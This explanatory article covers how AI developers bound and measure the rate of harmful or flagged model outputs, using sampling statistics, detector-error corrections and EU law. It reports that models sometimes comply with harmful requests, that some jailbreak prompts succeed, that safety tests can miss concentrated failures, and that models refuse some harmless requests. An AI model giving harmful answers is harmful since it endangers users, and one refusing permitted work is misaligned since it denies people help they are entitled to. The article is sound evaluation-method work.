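# Bounding how often flagged content may appear in AI system outputs

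## What does it mean to bound a rate instead of banning content?

Bounding the rate of flagged content means limiting how often an AI system may produce text that some check marks as unwanted, for instance to at most one answer in ten thousand. A ban would allow no such answers. Developers face this choice because language models generate text partly at random, so even a carefully trained model may occasionally produce text its developer never wanted.

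### One prompt, many completions

A language model is a program that continues text. The text it receives is the prompt, typically a user's question together with instructions from the developer. The text it returns is the completion. The model builds a completion one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole completion *x* in answer to a prompt *c* is therefore a product:

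p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

A great many different completions have a probability above zero, and the same question asked twice may bring two different answers.

Developers can make a model's outputs vary less by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt should always produce the same completion, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers traced the differences to the server,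 which processes requests in batches. Batch size varies with the load and affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers. When the engineers used software that kept the order constant, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Variation between answers matters more when one possible answer is a refusal and another is a set of instructions for fraud than when the answers are two names for Feynman's birthplace. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. This overstates how often a model switches between safe and harmful answers, because some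 changes are noise in the judge and a change from refusal to partial answer also counts. Even so, one answer to a request is weak evidence of how the model will answer it next time.

Counting unwanted completions requires a detector to sort them, which can be a word list, a trained classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. A completion is flagged if the detector marks it. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for software developers, describes a classifier that gives a text or image a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 categories, such as harassment or self-harm, along with a yes-or-no flag. A single frame from a war film scored 0.86 for violence and was flagged. OpenAI warns that a refusal can also be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses to do. The flagged rate (the share of completions that the detector marks) can therefore differ from the harmful rate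 (the share that are in fact harmful). OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the classifier, so a flagged rate of 1% this year and 1% next year may not measure the same thing.

### A ban and a ceiling

Under a bounded rate, flagged content may appear in at most a stated share of completions, whereas a hard ban allows it in none. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a short list of what it calls hard constraints, which cover especially high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in, such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack.

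Let *f(x)* equal 1 if the detector flags completion *x* and 0 if it does not. A bounded rate requires the average of *f* over the model's completions to be at most some number ε, while a ban requires it to be exactly zero. Since *f* is never negative, the average can be zero only if *f* is zero for every completion the model could produce, so a ban is a requirement on each completion. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) calls requirements on each item pointwise and requirements on the average distributional. In its example, every text must be about sport, an average of 1.0, and half of the texts must mention a female character, an average of 0.5. A reader can check any single text against the first requirement, but the second applies only to the texts as a group.

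A single flagged completion proves that a ban was breached, but it cannot prove that a rate limit above zero was exceeded. If a system with a 0.01% ceiling gives someone a harmful answer, that answer alone does not prove that the developer broke its commitment.

A ban is also a rule, and no measurement comes with it. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave; it contains hard rules that neither users nor outside developers can override. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. One reason it gives is that real use contains a long tail of odd cases which no training can cover. So a system may operate under a ban and still have a harmful rate above zero. What the ban settles is that every violation counts as a failure. (The Model Spec also contains defaults,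 which users may change. A default is no bounded rate either: it concerns who may alter the behaviour and leaves open how often the behaviour may occur.)

### A rate needs a denominator

A limit of "at most 1%" is incomplete unless it specifies what the 1% is a share of. Suppose 100 people hold a total of 1,000 conversations with a chatbot, each containing ten completions of 200 words. The detector flags 20 completions, each because of one word. Those 20 completions fall in ten conversations, which belong to five people.

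| Share of | Total | With a flag | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,000,000 | 20 | 0.001% |
| Completions | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Users | 100 | 5 | 5% |

All the figures are correct, even though the highest is 5,000 times the lowest. A developer who promised at most 1% has kept that promise by the first three counts but not the last.

Published figures show the same effect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often signs of a mental health crisis appear in ChatGPT use. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear for 0.07% of weekly active users but in 0.01% of messages. For suicidal planning or intent, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, though the message count also includes implicit signs and the user count does not. These rates measure distress rather than bad answers,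 but anyone setting a ceiling on bad answers also has to choose whether to count users or messages. A small percentage can still represent many people. The technology news site The Decoder multiplied the user estimates by roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal thinking.

The set of prompts matters as much as the unit. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored its then new GPT-5 model as 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI had picked the test cases because they were likely to cause failures, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the result does not mean that 9% of such conversations on ChatGPT go badly. A rate measured over all messages can instead make a system look too good. Messages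 with signs of suicidal intent are 0.05% of the total. If a model mishandles one in ten of them, the failures come to 0.005% of all messages, or one in 20,000. A developer could publish that figure in good faith, although the people who send such messages face a failure rate of one in ten.

Rates also fall when harmless traffic grows. A service with 100 harmful answers in a million has a harmful rate of 0.01%. If it then safely answers another million requests for recipes, the rate drops to 0.005%, although the number of harmful answers is still 100.

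### Equal rates, unequal risks

Three quantities are easy to confuse here, and a little notation keeps them apart. Let *h(x, c)* be 1 if completion *x* is a harmful answer to prompt *c*, and 0 otherwise. This is a fact about one text. The per-prompt probability is the chance that the model's next answer to a fixed prompt will be harmful:

r(c) = the sum, over all completions x, of p(x | c) × h(x, c)

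Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query-risk; Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability when the behaviour in question is harmful. The harmful rate over all traffic is the average of these probabilities, each weighted by the share *D(c)* of the traffic that the prompt makes up:

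R = the sum, over all prompts c, of D(c) × r(c)

No term in that sum can exceed the total, so r(c) is at most R divided by D(c). This bound restricts r(c) for common prompts but not for rare ones. If R is 0.01%, a prompt that accounts for 100 requests in a million could get a harmful answer every time.

Two systems can have the same rate of harmful answers but expose users to different risks. Suppose each gives, on average, 100 harmful answers per million prompts, a rate of 0.01%. In the first system, every prompt has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer. In the second, 0.1% of prompts (1,000 in a million) have a 10% chance and the rest have none. A person who submits one of the affected prompts faces a risk of one in ten on the second system, compared with one in ten thousand on the first. On either system, repeating that prompt raises the chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

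An ordinary test would probably not distinguish the two systems. If a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random and looks at one completion for each, the chance of seeing nothing harmful is about 90% for either system. Looking at 100 completions for each prompt reveals the difference. Both systems yield ten harmful answers on average, but the even system's are mostly spread across different prompts, while the patchy system's all come from affected prompts, of which a sample of 1,000 contains one on average. More than a third of such samples contain no affected prompts, so the developer sees nothing harmful from the patchy system.

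Jones and colleagues define measures for forecasting risk that reflect the same distinction. Their aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of many prompts gets one completion. For 10,000 prompts drawn at random, it is 63% on both systems. Their worst-query risk is the highest per-prompt probability in a set of prompts, which is 0.01% on the even system and 10% on the patchy one if the set includes an affected prompt. Which measure matters depends on who bears the harm. If the danger is that someone obtains a recipe for a poison and uses it on others, it is sensible to limit the total number of harmful answers. Even then, the average applies only if prompts arrive as they do in ordinary traffic. An attacker chooses his prompts, and on the patchy system he needs to find only one that works. The concentration can also help the developer, because finding and blocking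 the affected prompts brings the rate to zero. This isn't possible on the even system, where every prompt carries the same risk.

Real models show something of both patterns. Angell and colleagues gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B 313 plainly harmful requests, without trying to get around its safety training. When the model always chose the likeliest token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Small risks are therefore widespread, while large ones are concentrated in particular requests, and sometimes in a particular wording. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about one in eight million. Of 25 paraphrases, none written as an attack, the worst had a probability of 28%. The risk also varies with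 subject matter. In Larsen's data, requests that mentioned copyrighted text drew full compliance 45.9% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its answers overall.

### What a developer can promise

The word "bound" covers several commitments, and the two imaginary systems show how far apart they lie.

- On average: the harmful rate over a stated body of traffic is at most 0.01%. Both systems meet this, and it commits the developer to nothing about any particular prompt.
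- For most cases: at least 99.9% of prompts have a per-prompt probability below 1%. Both systems meet this as well, the patchy one with no room to spare. The people who ask the remaining 0.1% get no protection from it.
- For each prompt: no prompt has a per-prompt probability above 1%. The even system complies and the patchy one does not. Of all the promises this is the one that a worried user would want, and it is very hard to verify, because nobody can test every prompt and a paraphrase may behave quite differently from the original.
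- For a named output: the chance that the model produces one specific text in answer to a given prompt is below a stated figure. Jones and colleagues compute such chances for single sentences that contain dangerous chemical information. The computation is cheap, one pass through the model, but they caution that the result may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. The same information fits into many other sentences.
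- With stated statistical confidence: a developer has tested a sample and claims, say, 95% confidence that the harmful rate is below 0.01%. The 95% describes the method of testing. If the developer drew a fresh sample and repeated the whole exercise many times, the ceiling it announced would turn out too low in at most 5% of the repetitions. Such a qualification can accompany any of the other promises, and it holds only for traffic like that from which the sample came.

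## When is some flagged content tolerable, and when is none?

Developers can enforce a limit only on what the detector flags. Detectors miss some unwanted content and flag some acceptable content, so zero is not automatically the right limit, even for content a developer does not want.

### Most flags can be false

Suppose 0.1% of a model's completions are harmful, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million completions, 1,000 are harmful. The detector flags 900 of these and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless completions. The flagged rate is 1.089%, almost eleven times the harmful rate, and about 92% of the flags are false.

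A developer who blocked everything flagged would withhold 9,990 harmless answers to stop 900 harmful ones, and 100 harmful answers would still get through. Even if the model never gave another harmful answer, the detector would still flag 1% of its answers. To lower that rate, the developer would have to steer the model away from harmless text that resembles the harmful kind, such as crime fiction or medical advice about overdoses.

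The share of false flags depends heavily on how common harm is. The same detector gives these results at four different harmful rates:

| Harmful rate | Harmful completions flagged, per million | Harmless completions flagged, per million | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 52% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 99% |

As a model gets safer, each flag becomes weaker evidence of harm. A detector that works well on requests about weapons may be far too blunt for homework help. (A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the measured total for them, but the correction does not reveal which flags are the false ones.)

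Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *L* be the harm from one harmful answer and *b* the harm from withholding one harmless answer. At a harmful rate of 0.1%, blocking everything flagged prevents harm of 900*L* and causes harm of 9,990*b*, so it is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 11 times *b*. At a harmful rate of 0.01%, that threshold rises to about 111 times. Few people would give up eleven useful answers to avoid one swear word, but most would give up far more to stop one answer that encourages a suicidal person. A ban can therefore be justified even when 92% of flags are false, if the content is bad enough.

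Withholding some answers does more harm than withholding others, which the calculation ignores. For example, a parent who asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous for a toddler may need the answer within minutes. A developer can have people review flagged completions instead of blocking them, but at one minute each, the 10,890 flags per million completions would take about 180 hours to review, most of it spent on harmless text. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false flags, but the detector then misses more of the harmful answers.

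### Patterns that matter only in bulk

Some content is unwanted even though no single instance of it does any harm. One story with a female nurse and a male surgeon is harmless, but if 98 of every 100 hospital stories look like that, the model is spreading a stereotype. A ban would be absurd because no nurse in any story could then be a woman. The developer needs a target share with both a floor and a ceiling, as in Khalifa and colleagues' example, which requires half of all texts to mention a female character. Choosing the share is harder, because people will disagree about whether half or the proportion of real nurses who are women is fairer. The developer has to make that choice before trying to train the model towards it.

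Overused phrases are tolerable when they are rare. A columnist who ends one article a year with "only time will tell" annoys nobody. But if a model ends one in five answers that way, on a service that gives ten million answers a day, it produces the phrase two million times daily. Cutting the rate from 20% to 0.5% would remove nearly all of the annoyance. Cutting it to zero would gain almost nothing more, and the model could no longer translate the phrase or explain to a student why it is a cliché.

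Each harmful answer adds its own harm, so preventing the last one matters as much as preventing the first. A cliché becomes a problem only when readers start to notice the repetition, so a bounded rate is the right rule for clichés rather than a compromise on a ban.

### Bans that misfire

The easiest way to ban something is to tell the model not to produce it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) tested how well this works for single words by giving the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions that each had one natural one-word answer, such as the name of France's capital. The questions included idioms, facts and some surreal sentences with a word missing. The model received each question in two versions. One asked for a one-word answer, and the other also named the natural answer and told the model not to use it.

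Rana used the version without the ban to compute the word's baseline probability, which is the chance that the model would give that answer if it weren't forbidden. Rana then sampled 16 answers to each question with the ban, 40,000 in all. The forbidden word appeared in 5% of answers where its baseline probability was below 20%, in 44% where it was 80% or more, and in 14% to 22% for the ranges in between. The ban clearly reduced the use of the word, but it failed most often where the baseline probability was highest.

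Rana also found that the model's likeliest answer contained the forbidden word in 624 cases despite the ban. In 27.2% of these failures, the word was more probable with the ban than without it, apparently because naming the word prompted the model to use it. However, the word's probability also rose in 12.8% of the cases where the ban succeeded, and the count includes increases of any size. In another 39.9% of the failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than ten percentage points, but not by enough. So the ban usually failed because it was too weak. It seriously backfired mainly with words that the model was unlikely to use without it. In the 62 failures where the word's baseline probability was below 20%, the ban raised that probability by 41 percentage points on average. The ban worked in the other 942 cases with such a low baseline.

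An experiment on the model's internal state supports the idea that the ban itself caused some of the failures. For 250 questions, Rana replaced the model's internal state, late in its computation, with the state from the run without the ban. The swap raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 percentage points where the ban had worked, but lowered it by up to 15 points where the ban had failed, so in those failures the ban had made the word more likely. The sample drew equally on all levels of baseline probability, so it overrepresents the rare cases in which the ban typically backfires.

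Rana advises against naming the forbidden word, but the experiment did not test any wording that avoids it. It also covered only one fairly small model and one-word answers, which leave little room to comply. In a test with longer answers, naming the words helped a great deal. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two open models play Taboo in Italian. In this party game, a player describes a target word without using any of the related words on a list. They used 194 cards and counted any word with the same root as a forbidden word as a violation. Google's gemma-3-4b-it complied on 34.0% of the cards by chance when it had not seen the list, and on 91.2% when the list was in the prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 24.7% to 72.2%, and to 97.4% when it reasoned before answering. People who described words without preparation managed 82.1% under the same strict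 rule. When the researchers instead suppressed the forbidden concepts inside gemma's network without mentioning the words, compliance was only about 56%.

Candussio and colleagues then made the ban absolute by setting the probability of forbidden tokens to zero at every step. Gemma's compliance rose to 98.5%, but the method could block many tokens needlessly. One card listed the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation. The software also treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden words, and blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words that began with the same letters. Another version checked each word against the list after the model had completed it, and went back if it matched. This avoided most of the needless blocking, and Gemma still complied on 96.4% of the cards.

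With gpt-oss-20b, the token ban had a different side effect. It pushed the model towards using the target word, which nobody had told it to avoid. Without reasoning, the model produced valid descriptions for only 82.5% of the cards, and almost all the others gave away the target word. The valid descriptions were no worse overall, though. Eight annotators guessed the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under token bans and 23.4% of those written under prompt instructions. Each annotator saw only 20 cards, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

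All of this is a reason to test how a ban works before relying on it, and perhaps to add a filter after generation, as Rana recommends. It hardly justifies tolerating the content. If an instruction fails to stop a model from giving out a recipe for nerve gas, the developer needs a better safeguard.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), has proposed a distinction that helps decide when a rate is good enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions and only its average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

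In such a situation, a developer does not have to foresee every odd request. The model may handle a new kind of request badly until the developer retrains it on the new cases, but the loss in the meantime is small because each bad decision does little harm.

Christiano also gives this a mathematical form. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, assuming that the system behaves well afterwards. Let *k* be the number of decisions that pass before the developer can train on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is a total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, that grows no faster than

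ρ × k × √T

Dividing by *T* gives a bound on the average loss per decision of ρk/√T, up to a constant factor. This bound shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If ρ is 1, *k* is 1,000 and the constant is 1, the average loss is at most 0.1 after 100 million decisions and at most 0.01 after ten billion. The bound is uninformative for the first million decisions, because even a system that got every decision wrong would satisfy it.

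Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this kind for simple learning problems. For neural networks, Christiano argues only that similar guarantees are plausible. He assumes low stakes to isolate an easier problem that researchers can work on first, without claiming that the real world is low-stakes. For flagged content, this assumption means that a developer can rely on an average only if no single error would be disastrous and the developer can correct errors in time.

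An average measured from a sample can miss rare disasters. Suppose most errors do one unit of harm and one in a million does ten million. The true average is about 11 units per error, but a developer who examines 100,000 errors has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster and therefore estimating the average at 1.

Christiano's bound is also useful only when the damage possible before retraining is small compared with everything at stake, and that comparison can hide harm to individuals. On a service that answers ten billion questions, one death caused by a bad answer is a small part of the total, and that part shrinks as the service helps more people. Protecting individuals therefore requires a stricter condition, for instance that no single answer may do harm from which the person affected cannot recover. Clichés and most mistaken refusals meet this condition, but encouraging a suicidal person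 to attempt suicide does not, however rarely it happens.

To correct errors in time, a developer first has to notice them, and the detector in the example above misses one harmful answer in ten. In *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes on Christiano's distinction, awestover suggests that it then takes one to three months before a developer can train on new data. If a service gives ten million answers a day and a change in how people use it pushes the harmful rate to 0.1%, it will give 10,000 harmful answers a day, or 300,000 to 900,000 before the retrained model arrives. A filter can be quicker to change, but neither a new filter nor a new model can take back instructions that someone has already saved.

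Even when each decision meets both conditions, their combined effect can be bad. Christiano warns that things could get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand well enough to object to. The stereotyped nurses are a mild example, because a developer who inspects stories one at a time will never find a reason to retrain.

### Content for which no rate is acceptable

Sexual images of children, and sexual images of real people made without their consent, fail both conditions. One image is enough to do lasting harm to the person it shows, and changing the model won't remove copies that others have made. EU legislators also treat wholly synthetic sexual images of children as a grave threat, although the children shown may not exist, because such images risk normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. *L* in the earlier calculation is so large here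 that a provider should accept a great many false flags to stop one such image.

Those false flags still matter, because a detector that looks only for nudity will block some lawful uses, such as medical simulations, virtual fitting rooms and artistic nudes. Whether an image of an adult is acceptable may also depend on whether the person consented. A detector can't see that in the picture, so the provider has to establish consent in some other way.

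From 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds both kinds of material to the prohibitions in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits putting on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates such material. A new Article 5(1a) narrows the ban.

A provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, breaches the ban if the system is intended to produce the prohibited material, as with an app that undresses people in photographs without their consent. A provider also breaches it if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that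 the provider observes or others report. A deployer, meaning someone who uses the system under their own authority, breaches the ban only by using the system to make such material deliberately, so accidental generation does not count.

The provider of a general image generator must have adequate safeguards, so one unlawful image does not by itself put it in breach. The image may be evidence that the safeguards are inadequate, and the provider must act once it learns of the misuse. The person who made the image may be prosecuted under criminal law, which the new rules leave in place, and victims keep their remedies under national law.

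The regulation doesn't set a permitted rate or require proof that the rate is zero. Under its explanatory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce in each specific case the likelihood" of such material. This allows some remaining probability but doesn't specify how much, or whether "each specific case" means each system or each attempt to misuse it. Article 5(1a) itself sounds stricter because it requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome.

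A low average would probably not satisfy it if the failures were concentrated, as in the patchy system described earlier, so that one simple wording produced prohibited images nearly every time. That outcome would be reproducible in the ordinary sense of the word, and it would also be foreseeable once the wording was widely known.

The prohibitions were a late addition. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not contain them, and the Council and the European Parliament each put forward a version in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, describes the additions as rushed and points out that the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. This criticism is about how legislators made the rule and does not support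 a tolerated rate.

To check its safeguards, a provider has to let testers try to defeat them, but when the safeguards are against sexual images of children, a successful attempt creates material that the law forbids. The European Union makes an exception where national law recognises a defence for legitimate activities, and the recitals give adversarial testing to assess compliance as an example. A provider's ability to measure its failures directly may therefore depend on the country in which it tests.

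## How is the rate measured?

A developer can't inspect every answer a model gives, so it has to estimate the rate of harmful answers from a sample. This takes several steps, and errors can enter at each one. The developer decides which prompts the rate should cover, samples some of them, has the model answer them, labels the answers, calculates the share that are harmful, and estimates how far that share may be from the true rate.

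### From prompts to a percentage

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company forecast, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, how often the model would break content rules in ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI started with past text-only conversations between the previous model, GPT-5.5, and users who allow their data to be used for improving its models. It drew a sample in which each of these conversations had the same chance of selection. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a new final answer for each sampled conversation, and software labelled the results. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy.

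That figure does not cover people who keep their data out of training, or conversations about photographs. Because the new model generated only the last answer in each conversation, the method can't detect harm that builds up over several of its answers.

A developer also has to generate the answers under the conditions users will meet. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both handled harmful requests better on its chat website, claude.ai, than through the programming interface without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The website's system prompt contains safety instructions. One model can therefore have a lower rate of harmful answers on its maker's website than in another company's app.

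Labelling is especially difficult when violations are rare, and OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may then be imprecise. Its GPT-5.2 Instant model did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. OpenAI looked into the errors and found that some were the grader's. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi suspects a similar problem in Anthropic's results from November 2026, where the model may often be right when it departs from the grading rubric.

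### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose for now that the labels are correct. A developer draws *n* prompts at random, takes one completion for each and finds *x* harmful ones. The estimated rate is *x*/*n*, but another sample would have given a somewhat different number. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply a standard tool to this problem, the Clopper-Pearson confidence interval. For a confidence level of 1 − α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, the lower limit *v* and the upper limit *u* are the solutions of two equations:

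the sum, for k from x to n, of C(n, k) × vᵏ × (1 − v)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

the sum, for k from 0 to x, of C(n, k) × uᵏ × (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n*. A sample would contain *x* or more harmful answers 2.5% of the time if the true rate were the lower limit *v*, and *x* or fewer 2.5% of the time if it were the upper limit *u*. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1% and a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.184%. With 100 in 100,000, the estimate is the same, but the interval is narrower, from 0.081% to 0.122%.

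If the developer finds no harmful answer at all, the lower limit is zero. Only the term for *k* = 0 remains in the second equation, so (1 − u)ⁿ = α/2, and therefore

u = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n)

If a test of 10,000 completions finds no harmful ones, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 0.037%. A service that gives ten million answers a day could therefore still produce as many as about 3,700 harmful answers daily. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the developer needs about 36,900 completions with no harmful ones. About 30,000 are enough if the developer decides beforehand to state only an upper limit, because the whole 5% chance of error can then be assigned to that side. The calculation covers only prompts like those in the sample. OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish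 reliability across settings".

Simpler formulas can give impossible rates for rare events. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless test requests, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points, a range that includes negative rates. Clopper-Pearson limits always stay between 0 and 100%.

Confidence limits can move abruptly as samples accumulate. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly computed 99% intervals for the rate of harmful answers to a single prompt as they collected more samples. At a temperature of 0.7, no harmful answer appeared, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1.0, there were four harmful answers, and the limits jumped when those answers appeared. A developer who watches the interval and stops sampling when it looks favourable will therefore report an upper limit that is too low more often than the stated confidence level allows. To avoid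 this, the developer has to set the sample size in advance.

The method also requires independent results, and many completions of the same few prompts are not independent. On the patchy system described earlier, a test of 1,000 random prompts with 100 completions each finds no flagged content more than a third of the time. The formula then gives a ceiling of 0.0037%, well below the true rate of 0.01%. With 100,000 different prompts and one completion each, the chance of finding no flagged content would be about one in 22,000.

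### Correcting for detector error

Nazeri and colleagues assume the detector is always right. If it makes mistakes, an interval computed from its flags is an interval for the rate of flagged outputs, and the developer has to convert it into one for the true rate.

The conversion takes two properties of the detector. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful completions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless completions that it leaves alone. Flags come from both groups:

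flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. The detector in the earlier false-flag example had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99% and a flagged rate of 1.089%. The formula gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, the true rate of 0.1%.

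This worked because the two properties were known exactly. In practice the developer estimates them from examples that people have labelled. The flagged rate in this table is always 1.089%, and only the assumptions about the detector change:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.100% |
| 70% | 99.0% | 0.129% |
| 90% | 99.1% | 0.212% |
| 90% | 98.9% | −0.012% |

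An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity either doubles the result or makes it negative, while an error of 20 points in the sensitivity shifts it by less than a third. Because nearly all completions are harmless, a tenth of a point of specificity changes the number of harmless completions flagged by about 1,000 per million, as many as there are harmful completions. If 10% of completions were harmful, the same specificity error would make the formula return 10.1% instead of 10%.

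A developer would need people to check about 38,000 harmless completions to measure a specificity near 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point at 95% confidence. Getting within a hundredth of a point would take 3.8 million. Those completions must also resemble the traffic the developer wants to measure, because a detector that rarely flags recipes may often flag questions about medicines.

False flags widen the interval even when the specificity is known exactly. In this example, a sample of 10,000 completions contains about 109 flags, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9% to 1.3% for the flagged rate. After correction, the interval for the true rate runs from below zero to 0.35%. A perfect detector would typically have given an interval of 0.05% to 0.18% with the same number of completions.

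### Sampling by detector score

A developer can avoid the correction by using the detector only to decide which completions people should review. Many detectors produce a score, so the developer can sort completions into bands by score, review a random sample from each band and weight the results by the size of the bands:

estimated rate = the sum, over all bands, of (share of completions in the band) × (share of reviewed completions in the band that are harmful)

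Suppose the million completions from the false-flag example fall into three bands, and that 80 of the 100 harmful answers which the detector missed scored just below its threshold. With 10,000 reviews, a typical result might be:

| Band | Completions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 1,000 | 83 | 904 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 8 | 80 |
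| Low score | 969,110 | 7,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 984 harmful answers per million, close to the true 1,000. If the developer repeated the exercise many times, its estimates would have a standard deviation of about 110 per million. With 10,000 reviews spread evenly over all the completions, it would be about 320. The bands help because reviewers spend more time where harmful answers are common, and the weights keep those answers from counting too much.

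The low-score band remains a problem. Reviewers checked 7,000 answers from it and found none harmful, which gives an upper limit of 0.053%. In a band of this size, there could still be about 510 harmful answers. A kind of harm that the detector doesn't recognise would also end up in this band, so a developer who reviews only the high scores would miss it.

### Why rates drift

A measured rate can change while the model stays the same. It falls when harmless traffic grows, as in the earlier recipe example, and rises when difficult prompts become more common. If messages with signs of suicidal intent became twice as common, mishandled ones would double as a share of all messages, but the risk to each user who sends one would not rise.

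Changes to the detector have a similar effect. If the specificity in the false-flag example rose from 99% to 99.5%, the flagged rate would fall from 1.089% to 0.59%, even though the number of harmful answers stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.2 may be a real example. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that the classifiers mainly stopped blocking harmless requests. The number of blocks alone can't confirm that, because it would also fall if the classifiers missed more harmful requests or if users sent fewer of them.

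Developers also redefine what they count. OpenAI has merged its tests for hate and harassment. For its image generator, it switched from matching outputs against a list of categories to judging the risk of real harm. OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different system cards because policies, graders and test sets all change.

The safest comparison changes only the model. OpenAI ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through its simulation and found only two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed answers about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and did not correct for the number of categories, so one of the two changes could well be noise.

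OpenAI checked the simulation itself by having GPT-5.5 rewrite answers from its own past conversations. The simulated rates differed from the real ones by a median factor of 1.2, and by more in rare categories. Chance explains much of this. If two runs contain *k*₁ and *k*₂ flagged turns, the natural logarithm of the ratio between their rates has a variance of about 1/*k*₁ + 1/*k*₂. With 20 flagged turns in each run, chance alone could make two identical models appear to differ by a factor of up to 1.7 (a 90% range). With 200 in each, the factor drops to 1.2. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecast it had made before releasing GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

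### Published rates

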